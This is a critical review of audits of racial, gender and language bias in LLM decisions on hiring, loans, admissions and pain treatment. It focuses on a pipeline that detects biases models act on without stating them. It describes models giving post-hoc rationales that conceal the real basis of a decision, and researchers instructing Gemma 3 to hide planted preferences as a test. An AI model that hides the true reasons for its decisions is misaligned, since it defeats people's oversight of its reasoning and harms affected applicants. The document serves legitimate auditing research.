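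Across 7,909 decisions, four of 34 tests were significant after correction. All four were in hiring, two with Sonnet and one each with Fable and Llama 3.1 8B. In each, versions with White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. Each gap is between the highest and lowest of six groups, so chance probably inflates it. In one test, Sonnet advanced 50% of the versions with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names.

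These four results are modest evidence. They became significant only after Morla and colleagues doubled the number of hiring profiles in the benchmark from 12 to 24. Two tests with Haiku narrowly missed significance. White men came last in one and Black men in the other, which had the largest gap in the study (4.5 points). Even so, the four significant results agree with most résumé audits of recent models, and with the slightly higher ratings for Black applicants that Vohra and Ravikiran found.

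### Null results on pain treatment

It is well documented that doctors in the United States have long given Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some of them the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The models assessed 6 cases written for the study and, in most configurations, 50 from an existing clinician-written set. Labels or names indicated the patients' race and sex, and the researchers compared every other group with White men.

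None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. This null result is strong for pain ratings, where 237 of 238 differences on the clinician's cases were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. It is weaker for opioids, where the researchers needed a margin of 16 percentage points to cover every difference in how often models offered them. A smaller first study, with four models and six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 points, and far smaller differences would matter to patients.

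When the researchers corrected for multiple tests only within each model, six differences remained significant. All six favoured Black patients and came from cases that stated race explicitly. The largest gap in treatment was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered Black men opioids 10 percentage points more often than White men.

Ministral 3 changed its decision on strong opioids in 16% of pairs when Young and Matthews changed only the seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. It did so in 19% of pairs when they also changed the patient's name. Without the 16% noise floor for comparison, the 19% would look like a serious bias.

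Using a single name could also have misled the researchers. Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two White men's names in the study. The model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had compared other patients only with Greg Baker, they might have reported a general preference for women and minority patients. These differences are tiny and were not formally tested, but they are a good reason to use several names per group.

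### What these studies could have missed

The null results come mostly from short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran's rating instructions were three sentences long and included no job description or employer. None of the newer studies added a company's description of itself, so they don't contradict the large gaps that Karvonen and Marks found when they included one. That text may have widened the gaps by doing more than making models more selective. Vohra and Ravikiran's models accepted 56% of job applicants, about the same share as several models accepted with the company text, and still showed no gap. This evidence is weak because Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models and fewer applicants.

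Names were also the only cue in the studies by Lukk, by Morla and colleagues, and by Vohra and Ravikiran. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models inferred race from the names. Morla and colleagues did, and four models and a panel of ten people all identified the intended race of every name in *AgentFairBench*. Full names therefore seem to signal race much better than the first names in Tonneau and colleagues' study. However, two of the four models usually took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born, so a gap for that group could also reflect assumptions about immigration.

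The most important limit is sample size. With 24 profiles and two runs of each, *AgentFairBench* has a 66% chance of detecting a shift half as large as a model's random variation, and a lower chance of detecting smaller shifts. Many of the gaps in large résumé audits are only one or two percentage points. If changing the name alters 5% of decisions, the formula for the minimum detectable effect implies that an auditor needs about 3,900 matched pairs to detect a one-point gap reliably. A study with a few dozen profiles can easily miss such a gap, but at an employer that screened 50,000 applicants from each of two groups, it would mean 500 fewer invitations for one group.

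## An automated pipeline and what it found again

Most manual audits test one or two attributes that researchers already suspect. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues presented a pipeline designed to test dozens at once, including some nobody had thought of. The pipeline needs only a set of applications and a model's answers to them, so it works even on models whose internal calculations are private.

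The researchers ran the pipeline on three tasks. The hiring task uses 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's dataset, and the model decides whether to interview each candidate for a software engineering job at Meta. In the other two tasks, it approves or rejects 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model wrote out its reasoning before deciding.

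The 1,336 résumés are probably four versions each of 334 originals. Veldanda and colleagues' set has 334 résumés, and Karvonen and Marks made four versions of each résumé they used, which would give exactly 1,336. If so, the hiring results are based on only 334 original résumés, and a significance test that treats all 1,336 as independent will give *p*-values that are somewhat too small.

### The two conditions

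For each application *x* and each attribute, the pipeline makes a version *x*⁺ that promotes the attribute and a version *x*⁻ that removes or reverses it. For gender, these could be a résumé with a man's name and the same résumé with a woman's. *D*⁺ is the set of pairs in which the model accepts only *x*⁺, and *D*⁻ the set in which it accepts only *x*⁻. The attribute is an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

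1. It influences decisions. The sizes of *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ differ significantly by McNemar's test.
2. The model rarely cites it. Among the discordant pairs, the share in which either answer gives the attribute as a reason is at most *τ*, which Arcuschin and colleagues set at 30%.

An answer that only repeats a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but one that mentions the attribute to dismiss it, for example by calling it "not a factor", does.

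The models usually cited the attribute much less often than the 30% limit, which sounds high for a bias that is supposed to be hidden. For the six biases that the paper illustrates with a discordant pair, they cited it in 1 to 12% of such pairs.

### Proposing attributes from 30 applications

The pipeline first uses an embedding model to sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts, then picks three from each group. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, o3 writes one edit that adds it, one that removes it, and a short guide to recognising it in a chain of thought. The pipeline never gives o3 the tested model's answers.

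o3 gets no list of attributes, but its instructions are to consider what a "malicious or biased human" might pick up on, and to pay special attention to things that shouldn't matter, such as protected attributes. The résumés also come from an audit of race and gender, and have a name and pronouns at the top. It is unsurprising that o3 proposed gender and race, so finding those biases again is better evidence for the stages that test the proposals than for the stage that makes them.

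### Rewriting the applications and rejecting flawed pairs

GPT-4.1-mini then applies the edits to the applications. To check that nothing else important changed, GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs for each attribute from 1 (not a valid comparison) to 5 (only the attribute changed). The pipeline keeps an attribute only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.

| | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
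| Attributes proposed | 260 | 256 | 131 |
| Removed as duplicates | 3 | 65 | 23 |
| Removed for flawed pairs | 167 | 39 | 29 |
| Left to test | 90 | 152 | 79 |

Résumés were the hardest to edit without changing more than the intended attribute. GPT-4.1-mini added accomplishments when it lengthened a résumé and deleted them when it shortened one. To vary the prestige of an applicant's school, it replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. To make an applicant seem younger, it cut the work history to three years.

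That last failure limits what we can conclude about age. Bone and colleagues found that recent models favour younger applicants by 5.7 points on average, a bigger gap than for race or gender. The pipeline reported no age bias in hiring, but it had thrown out this test of age before running it on any model.

One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand to check GPT-5.2's ratings. The two ratings were within one point for 80% of the pairs. This is a loose standard, because one point separates a 3, which counts against an attribute, from a 4, which counts in its favour.

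### Testing in growing batches

Before testing any pairs, the pipeline checks the model's answers to 200 of the original applications and drops any attribute that more than 30% of the answers cite as a reason. It then starts with about 200 pairs for each remaining attribute, 20 from each group of applications, and doubles the number per group at each stage. A run takes four to six stages. At every stage, the pipeline repeats the citation check on the discordant pairs before applying McNemar's test.

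The significance threshold starts from a Bonferroni correction. For GPT-4.1 in hiring, 76 attributes passed the first citation check, so the final threshold was 0.05 / 76, or about 0.00066. Testing the same attribute again at every stage gives chance more opportunities, so the earlier stages need a stricter threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues use a rule from clinical trials, named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming:

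threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*)).

Here *t* is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the cut-off that matches the final threshold, here 3.41. Halfway through the applications, *t* is 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.0000015, so an attribute must have a very lopsided split to pass that early. The pipeline also stops testing an attribute once it has at least 25 discordant pairs and its chance of ever reaching significance, estimated by simulation, is below 1%.

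Searching this widely makes the pipeline less sensitive to each attribute. With a threshold of 0.00066 instead of 0.05, the 2.8 in the earlier formula for the minimum detectable effect becomes about 4.2. If 10% of pairs are discordant, the pipeline can reliably detect only gaps of about 3.7 points or more with 1,336 pairs. Nearly all the gaps Gao and colleagues found were smaller than that, so missing a one-point gap doesn't contradict their findings.

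### Gaps in hiring, loans and admissions

The table gives the gaps the pipeline reported, in percentage points, all of which favour women or the minority group. Where there is a range, o3 had generated several versions of the same attribute, such as changing the first name, changing the pronouns or writing "male" before a job title, and more than one passed. A dash means the pipeline reported no unverbalised bias.

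| Model | Hiring: women | Hiring: Black applicants | Loans: women | Loans: ethnic minorities | Admissions: women | Admissions: ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 2.1 | – | – | 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | – | 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 2.7–2.8 | – | 4.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 1.5–1.7 | – | 2.6–2.7 | 2.6–2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | 2.1 | – | – | – |
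| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | 6.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | – | 3.7–6.0 | – | 4.6 |

Most of the race results in hiring come from changing the applicant's name, though some versions also add membership in Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity. A model can infer more than race from a fraternity, as it can from the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

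In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 also approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. It cited religion in 12.4% of the discordant pairs. This result is useful because so few audits cover religion in real decisions, but it combines all minority religions into one figure, so it can't confirm or contradict a finding about Muslim applicants in particular.

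Arcuschin and colleagues note that only 35 of their 52 reported biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although all 52 passed strict thresholds. The intervals are this wide because they were calculated with the Agresti-Caffo method, which treats the paired answers as independent samples. For Claude's 6.0-point preference for applicants from ethnic minorities, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points. The *p*-value and the 1,490 pairs imply a paired interval of roughly 4.4 to 7.6. The 17 biases whose published intervals include zero are therefore less doubtful than they look.

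They also describe their gaps as lower bounds, because the strict design suppresses borderline results. That is a good reason to think there are more biases than the pipeline reported, but the reported gaps are probably too large. If the true gap is 2 points and the design can reliably detect only gaps of 3.7 points or more, the pipeline will mostly report it in runs where chance has made it look bigger.

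### The same models in the manual audit

Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring gaps of about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 points in Karvonen and Marks's audit. They attribute the difference to the chain of thought, which they say reduces bias.

The four models that appear in both studies can be compared more closely. The manual audit's figures are the averages with Meta's company text. Every gap favours Black applicants or women.

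| Model | Race: manual audit | Race: pipeline | Gender: manual audit | Gender: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | none reported |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | none reported | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | none reported | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9 | 3.0–3.7 | 4.9 | 2.8–5.1 |

The racial gaps are smaller in the pipeline, but the gender gaps are about the same or larger. If written reasoning reduced bias in general, both should have shrunk. Karvonen and Marks's results with written reasoning were also mixed, since Gemini's racial gap almost vanished in one setting and returned in another.

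The mix of applicants may explain part of the difference in the race results. Karvonen and Marks used only information-technology résumés, while the pipeline also tested schoolteachers' résumés for the software engineering job. A model will reject most of the schoolteachers whatever their names, which leaves fewer close decisions that a name could change. But this would also shrink gender gaps, so it can't explain the whole difference.

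The pipeline found the expected bias in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute. In each of the other three, it had discarded at least one version of the attribute because the model cited it too often. This is puzzling for Gemini, because Karvonen and Marks found that none of its explanations mentioned race as a factor. Some of the pipeline's versions may have made race more obvious than a name does, or the citation check may have produced false positives.

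### One janitor, two decisions

The paper prints several discordant pairs. In the most striking, Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor from Dayton, Ohio, asks Claude Sonnet 4 for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. He earns $156,564 a year, has a credit score of 567 and spends 4% of his income on debt. One version describes him as Caucasian and the other as African American.

Claude rejected the Caucasian applicant and approved the African American applicant, and neither answer gave ethnicity as a reason. In the rejection, it wrote that janitors usually earn $25,000 to $40,000, that the stated income didn't fit the job, and that fraud was possible. In the approval, it described the identical income as strong and well above the national median, and the low credit score as not ideal but not prohibitive.

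Each explanation makes sense on its own. A loan officer should be suspicious of a janitor earning $156,564 (an odd combination that comes from the synthetic data), and a borrower with that income could afford the repayments. But Claude changed which of these facts it treated as decisive.

One such pair proves little, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and answered each version only once. Claude might have given a different answer if it had been run again on the same application. The totals are more convincing. The gap and *p*-value imply about 150 discordant pairs, of which roughly 120 favoured the minority applicant and 30 the other. If random variation is equally likely to favour either applicant, it would account for about 30 of those 120, and ethnicity for most of the rest.

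### Spanish, English and formal tone

Six of the 52 biases concern language, and Arcuschin and colleagues present them as new. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking job applicants by 4.0 points. In the loan task, three models favoured applications in good English over versions with grammatical errors: Gemma 3 27B by 4.8 points, Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 2.1. The two Gemma models also favoured formal over casual writing, by 4.4 and 3.3 points.

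The Spanish result could reflect a preference for people who speak another language, or for people who seem Hispanic. To separate these, the researchers added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models:

| Model | Spanish | French | German | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
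| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |

A plus sign means the language raised the acceptance rate, in percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues read this as a sign of an ethnic or cultural component, since French and German had little effect. None of the gaps is significant after correction, and QwQ-32B, the model with the original bias, was not among the four. Spanish is also by far the most useful second language for an American employer, so a preference for it over German may have nothing to do with ethnicity. In the main run, some of the Spanish versions also added other details, such as experience of translating documents or of bilingual education.

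The preference for good English is easier to interpret, because the financial details stay the same and grammar has little bearing on whether someone can repay a loan. It would put applicants who learned English late in life at a disadvantage, and perhaps those who write in a dialect, although the pipeline tested errors and not dialect.

The researchers then tested these attributes in the other tasks. Formal tone had no significant effect in hiring, and neither did Spanish in loans or admissions. Good English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, several times the effect of any bias on the pipeline's list. It isn't on that list because the model cited it in 79% of its answers.

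Other large effects are missing for the same reason. Living near the job added 20 points in one hiring test, and a stated willingness to learn added 18. Employers may consider these criteria fair. But because the pipeline leaves out whatever the model openly discusses, reading its output as a ranking of what influences a model most would be misleading.

### Checking the citation detector against people

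The second condition of the definition depends on a language model, GPT-5-mini, which reads each answer and decides whether it cites the attribute. To test it, two of the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-5-mini agreed with the human consensus on 84% of the answers. Chance would have produced about 51% agreement, so its kappa is (0.84 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.67. Six of the seven other models tested did better, and the best two, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.2, reached 90%.

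The published accuracy and F1 score imply that GPT-5-mini flagged 46 answers as citing the attribute, 13 of them wrongly, and missed only three that did cite it among the other 54. So when the pipeline reports that a model rarely cited an attribute, it is probably right. But it will also discard some real unverbalised biases, because GPT-5-mini often confused mentioning something with using it as a reason. For example, it treated any discussion of an applicant's work history as a preference for experience.

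The sample was small, and the people who labelled it had designed the pipeline. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 10% of the 79 answers where the human labels were clear and on a third of the other 21.

### Why Grok's list is so short

The pipeline reported six unverbalised biases for Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring alone, but only three for Grok 4.1 Fast across all three tasks. Two of Grok's biases favoured Black job applicants and one favoured women applying for loans.

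Grok cites demographics far more often than the other models do. In 67.5% of its answers to the original applications in the admissions task, Grok cited whether the applicant seemed to belong to a racial minority. GPT-4.1 did so in 6% and Claude in 1%. Grok inferred ethnicity from surnames and counted diversity in an applicant's favour, although nobody had asked it to consider diversity. In loan decisions, it sometimes wrote that demographics were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The pipeline counts even that as a citation, so it discarded many of Grok's attributes, including 69 of the 79 in admissions at the first citation check.

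Grok's short list is a poor reason for an employer to choose it, since a model can openly favour a group and still have no unverbalised bias. Arcuschin and colleagues go further and say that Grok's underlying biases still exist. The three reported biases support this for hiring and loans. There is little evidence for it elsewhere, because the pipeline never compares paired versions for an attribute that fails the first check. The pipeline flagged 27 attributes in some other model but not in Grok, and Arcuschin and colleagues attribute only ten of these to Grok's openness. For the other 17, the effect was not significant.

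The results for the other six models have the same gap, and it is larger than the published tables suggest. The pipeline considered 1,926 combinations of model and attribute for these models. It reported 49 as unverbalised biases and found 323 not significant. It dropped 875 because the model already cited the attribute in its ordinary answers, and 679 because the model cited it in discordant pairs. The tables describe both dropped groups as significant but verbalised. But the algorithm checks for citations before it tests for significance, so for most of those 1,554 combinations it is unknown whether the attribute affected decisions.

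This confusion undermines one of the paper's side results. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base. They report that both cited about 97% of their significant biases in the loan task, and conclude that training a model to reason does not make its explanations more candid. For QwQ, the 97% is 96 out of 99, but the 99 counts every attribute that passed the first citation check, significant or not, and the 96 includes 25 that the pipeline's records list as not significant. The calculation therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be right.

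### What 52 biases cost

The study took 3.9 million requests and cost $5,043 at January 2026 prices, or about $97 for each of the 52 biases. The answers to the paired applications cost $3,512, the rewriting cost $1,247, and having o3 propose the attributes cost $1.19. Stopping early saved roughly a third of the cost of a full run.

Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,487, and the two Gemma models cost $66 together. These figures exclude the shared cost of preparing the applications.

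Some of the 52 results repeat the same finding. Claude's preference for women in hiring counts four times, because four versions of the gender attribute passed. Counting each combination of model, task and type of bias once leaves 31, at about $163 each. That is still cheap, but it covers only computing, not the researchers' time. Somebody also has to examine each result, because the pipeline can't tell an unfair preference from a sensible one.

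### Other ways to automate the search

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, ICLR 2026) automates the search for a different kind of bias, found in models that grade other models' work by choosing the better of two answers. The system starts with a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A larger model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of these biases, for example by padding it out. If the grading model chooses the rewritten answer, it has to explain why, and the larger model checks the explanation for signs of other biases. The system adds a new bias to the list if answers rewritten to exploit it raise the grading model's error rate on a separate test.

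In this way, they found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven models. The system accepts a bias if the error rate increases at all, without a significance test. For one model, it accepted "moral licensing" because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three answers out of about 600. Arcuschin and colleagues use far stricter thresholds.

Lai and colleagues also started the search from five social biases, including racial stereotypes, gender stereotypes and reactions to names. Because the search then found almost no social biases, they suggest that grading models are largely unaffected by them. The design can't support this conclusion. The system removes any candidate that matches a bias already in the library before testing it, so it could never rediscover the gender and race biases it started from. Many of the test questions are also about mathematics or code,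 where an answer seldom mentions a person.

None of the other related systems appears to use the hiring audits as a check. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for hidden preferences in reward models, which score answers during another model's training, but the preferences are not demographic. The *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) finds concepts that a model links to particular identities in the text it writes, but the text involves no decisions about people. Alexander, Li and Licamele (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, study decisions in 506 everyday scenarios, but the model plays a person of a given race, gender or political outlook. The results therefore concern how the model portrays such people's choices, not how it treats them as applicants.

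*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) automates the measurement of bias rather than its discovery. Auditors name two groups in advance, and the method picks the texts that will most quickly narrow the estimate of how much a model's accuracy differs between them. In a hate-speech classifier with a planted bias, it needed 144 requests to get within the target error, while ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956. With GPT-4.1-mini identifying people's occupations from their biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. Choosing paired applications this way might make the pipeline cheaper, since most of its budget goes on answers to them. The method would need adapting first, because it compares accuracy on texts about different people, not decisions on two versions of one application.

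## How much finding known biases again proves

Karvonen and Marks's audit and Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline tested four of the same models for race and gender bias. The pipeline reported the same bias as the audit in five of these eight comparisons and the opposite bias in none. This agreement is good evidence for the pipeline only if a faulty pipeline would probably not have produced it. Arcuschin and colleagues also reran earlier studies as loan decisions, planted preferences in a model, and repeated the same search several times.

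### Earlier studies rerun as loan decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues reran earlier comparisons by putting the same groups into loan applications. They used GPT-3.5-turbo for the groups from Demidova and colleagues' debates and Hemmatian and colleagues' violent completions. For the groups from the SALT benchmark, they used Gemma-2-9B-it, which Arif and colleagues had tested themselves. A fourth rerun concerned political opinions. The gaps below are in percentage points of loan approvals.

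| Earlier result | Result in the loan task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Demidova, English: women win most debates | favours women, 3.3 | same direction |
| Demidova, English: African American, Asian and Middle Eastern speakers do best | favours Black over White applicants, 4.5 and 5.0 (two wordings), and Asian over European names, 3.3 | same direction |
| Demidova, English: Christianity dominates | favours Muslims over Christians, 3.2, and over Jews, 4.2 | opposite direction |
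| Demidova, Arabic: Islam does better than in English | no religious effect | not found |
| Demidova, Russian: Christianity dominates | no effect of any kind | not found |
| Hemmatian and colleagues: stories about Muslims are more violent | favours Muslims in four of five significant comparisons | different kind of outcome |
| Arif and colleagues: women and African Americans do well | favours women, 2.2, and African Americans, 1.8 | same direction, not significant |

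None of the original studies asked a model to decide on a loan, so if a rerun finds nothing, the pipeline may have missed a bias, or the model may not have that bias when it judges loans. A match is also hard to credit to the pipeline's search, because the researchers took the categories from the earlier studies instead of having o3 generate them.

Arcuschin and colleagues write that the English results confirm gender, religion and race biases. For religion, the results confirm only that the model treated religious groups differently. If the debate result is used as a reference finding, the preference for Muslims over Christians counts as a reversal.

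The rerun of Hemmatian and colleagues' study produced seven significant gaps. The model favoured Muslims over Buddhists and Jews when the application stated the religion, but it favoured Buddhists over Muslims by 3.2 points when a name suggested the religion. With names, it also favoured Muslims over Christians (by 3.5 points) and Hindus (3.0), and Buddhists over Hindus (4.8) and Christians (4.6). Part of the Buddhist advantage may be ethnic, because a name typical of Buddhists probably also suggests an Asian applicant, and the same model favoured Asian over European names in the other rerun.

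Some of the labels in these reruns are wrong, or follow a rule that the paper doesn't give. The paper labels four gaps "verbalised" although their average citation rates are 0, 9, 10 and 11%, all below its 30% limit, and it labels a gap with a rate of 15% "unverbalised". Under the 30% rule, all 14 significant gaps in the two GPT-3.5 reruns are unverbalised, rather than the ten it reports. This matters because Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that someone reading the model's reasoning could catch the other four. That reader would find no mention of ethnicity for the Asian and European names.

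### The null result on SALT

The SALT rerun tested 281 attributes and found no significant effect of gender, race or religion. Arif and colleagues had given the same model a gender score of −0.44 across their tasks, which, if there were no ties, means the women's versions won about 72% of comparisons. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the task, which may be true, but the rerun was a weak test of it.

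With 281 attributes, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 281, or 0.000178. The preference for women was 2.2 points with a *p*-value of 0.003, which implies a standard error of about 0.74 points. A gap must be about 4.6 standard errors, or 3.4 points here, to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. The largest gender gap in the pipeline's main loan runs was 2.8 points, so this rerun could easily have missed a gap of that size.

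Three of the demographic comparisons had *p*-values below 0.05. One favoured women and two favoured African Americans (*p* = 0.002 and 0.039), all in the direction Arif and colleagues reported. With more than two dozen comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05, but seldom two at 0.003 or less. I therefore read the rerun as weak evidence for small effects in the original direction.

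The correction was also stricter than necessary for checking an earlier finding, because a researcher who tests only one result, named in advance, has one chance of a false positive.

By the paper's own significance threshold, this rerun found no significant attributes. The paper reports one as significant, a lower loan-to-income ratio with a gap of 3.7 points, but its *p*-value of 0.001 is more than five times the threshold.

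### Planted preferences

Planting a bias in a model avoids doubt about whether the reference finding is true. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a preference about each of 20 attributes in the loan task, once in each direction. They told the model to hide each preference in one case and state it openly in another, for a total of 80 cases.

| | Cases | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference, which the pipeline should report | 40 | 34 (85%) |
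| Open preference, which the pipeline should discard as verbalised | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| All | 80 | 74 (92.5%) |

The 85% on hidden cases is more informative than the overall score, because a pipeline that never reported anything would have handled every open preference correctly and scored 50% overall. With only 40 hidden cases, the 95% interval around the 85% runs from about 71% to 93%, and it should be somewhat wider because the 40 cases are 20 attributes used twice.

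The pipeline got the direction right for all 34 hidden preferences it found. It missed six others that had a significant effect on the decisions, because the citation detector wrongly flagged them as mentioned by the model. Arcuschin and colleagues think this error is most likely for ethnicity and religion, because related words can appear in ordinary financial reasoning. The manual audits supply reference findings for both attributes, among others.

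The test doesn't check the step that proposes attributes, because all 20 came from the pipeline's own list. It also included no cases without a planted preference, so it can't give a false alarm rate. Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of known sizes, but this paper doesn't report how many percentage points each preference added, and its researchers meant the hidden ones to be strong. The 85% may therefore not apply to biases of 2 to 5 points, the range of most of the main results.

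### Running the same search again

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. The runs never contradicted each other on direction, but they differed in what they found:

| Bias | Runs that reported it |
|---|---|
| Favours women | 5 of 5 |
| Favours good English | 4 of 5 |
| Favours formal tone | 4 of 5 |
| Favours ethnic minorities | 2 of 5 |

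The main run on this model detected no ethnic bias in loans, but two of the five repeats did. Someone who saw only the main run might conclude that there was none.

If each run had a 40% chance of detecting the bias, one run would usually miss it, but three runs would find it at least once with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The 40% is an estimate from only five runs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Repeating the search also raises the chance of a false alarm, so an auditor who does it should report how many runs found each bias, not just list every bias that appeared.

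The researchers separately had the rewriting model rewrite the résumés three times for each of nine attributes. They gave each set to Gemma 3 12B at temperature zero, with the citation filter and early stopping switched off. The standard deviation of an attribute's estimates across the three sets averaged 0.64 points, and no attribute's effect changed direction. But for one gender attribute, the gap in favour of women was 2.0 points with two of the sets and 0.2 with the third. Whether the pipeline rediscovers a gender bias of this size can therefore depend on which rewrites the model produces.

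In its main runs, the pipeline had reported four of the nine attributes as biases. Those four had an average gap of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the other five. Willingness to relocate had a gap of 2.8 points, larger than any of the reported biases. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pipeline had reported the four mostly in other models. Still, it suggests that being on the pipeline's list is not a reliable sign of a large effect.

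### Gender and race are easy to guess

o3's instructions mention protected attributes, and the résumés begin with a name and pronouns, so finding gender and race biases again is very little evidence that the pipeline would identify a bias nobody expected.

Arcuschin and colleagues reply that users can change the instructions to target other kinds of attribute, or bypass them by supplying their own list. They also accept that the pipeline can't find what o3 doesn't propose, and say that this is true of any automated method. Both points are fair, but a user who supplies the list is using the pipeline to measure biases, not to discover them. Measuring biases is useful, but the reruns are evidence only about how well the pipeline does that.

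The preferences for Spanish, good English and formal writing are more impressive as discoveries, because the instructions didn't name them. But no manual audit had measured them in these tasks, so there was nothing to compare them with. A better test of the proposing step would use an effect that auditors have measured but that few people would guess. Karvonen and Marks's anonymous résumés would work, because their only racial cue was a line about a college's alumni network. Researchers could remove the sentence about protected attributes from o3's instructions and see whether o3 still proposed the college.

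### The same résumés and the same rewriting

Another weakness of the hiring check is that the pipeline used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and both studies asked about a job at Meta. If something peculiar to those résumés made the models favour women, both studies would find that preference. The overlap is useful for checking the pipeline, which should find the same bias in the same résumés, but it means the agreement isn't independent evidence that the models favour women in hiring generally. The task also covers only one job, in software engineering, and Arcuschin and colleagues say they don't know whether the preference would hold for nurses or chief executives.

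They also consider whether the rewriting introduced the biases. They answer that the quality check removed 42% of the attributes, and that the biases ran in the same direction across thousands of applications, three tasks and several companies' models. For six of the models, all 22 gender results favour women and all 21 results on race, ethnicity or religion favour minorities.

That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the applications once and every model read the same versions. If it made the women's applications slightly better, all the models might have favoured women for that reason. The counts also include several versions of the same attribute, and come to 22 combinations of model, task and type of bias when race, ethnicity and religion count as one type.

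Karvonen and Marks changed names, email addresses and pronouns without having a language model rewrite the résumés. The models they tested still favoured women and Black applicants, which a flaw in GPT-4.1-mini's writing can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also point to Karvonen and Marks's experiments on the models' activations, which are good evidence that race and gender themselves affected the decisions. Finding the known biases again is therefore more convincing as a check on the rewriting than on the search.

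### What "not significant" includes

Readers can't count the pipeline's failures without knowing which attributes it tested. Arcuschin and colleagues mark many cells in their main tables as not significant, and according to the note beneath the tables, these include attributes that o3 never proposed for the model in question. But they also report preparing the attributes once for each task and starting every model's run with the same number of them. If all the models shared one list, it is unclear how an attribute could be missing for just one of them.

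If the pipeline tested an attribute on 1,300 résumés and found no effect, that result is some evidence against a large bias, but the pipeline provides no evidence about attributes it never tested.

Arcuschin and colleagues say they chose a strict design because they would rather miss real biases than report false ones, and that users can loosen the thresholds. This is a reasonable choice for a tool whose results may lead to accusations of discrimination. But when the tool doesn't report a bias, readers can't interpret that result without knowing how large the bias would have had to be to be detected.

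### Which gaps 1,600 pairs can reveal

Suppose that a pipeline tests an attribute on 1,600 matched pairs, that 20% of them are discordant, and that the corrected threshold is 0.001. The minimum detectable effect at 80% probability is

(3.29 + 0.84) × √(0.20 / 1,600) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

The 3.29 is the number of standard errors a result needs to pass the threshold, and adding the 0.84 raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%. Gao and colleagues found racial gaps of at most 3.0 points in their 14 models, so this design couldn't reliably detect any of them.

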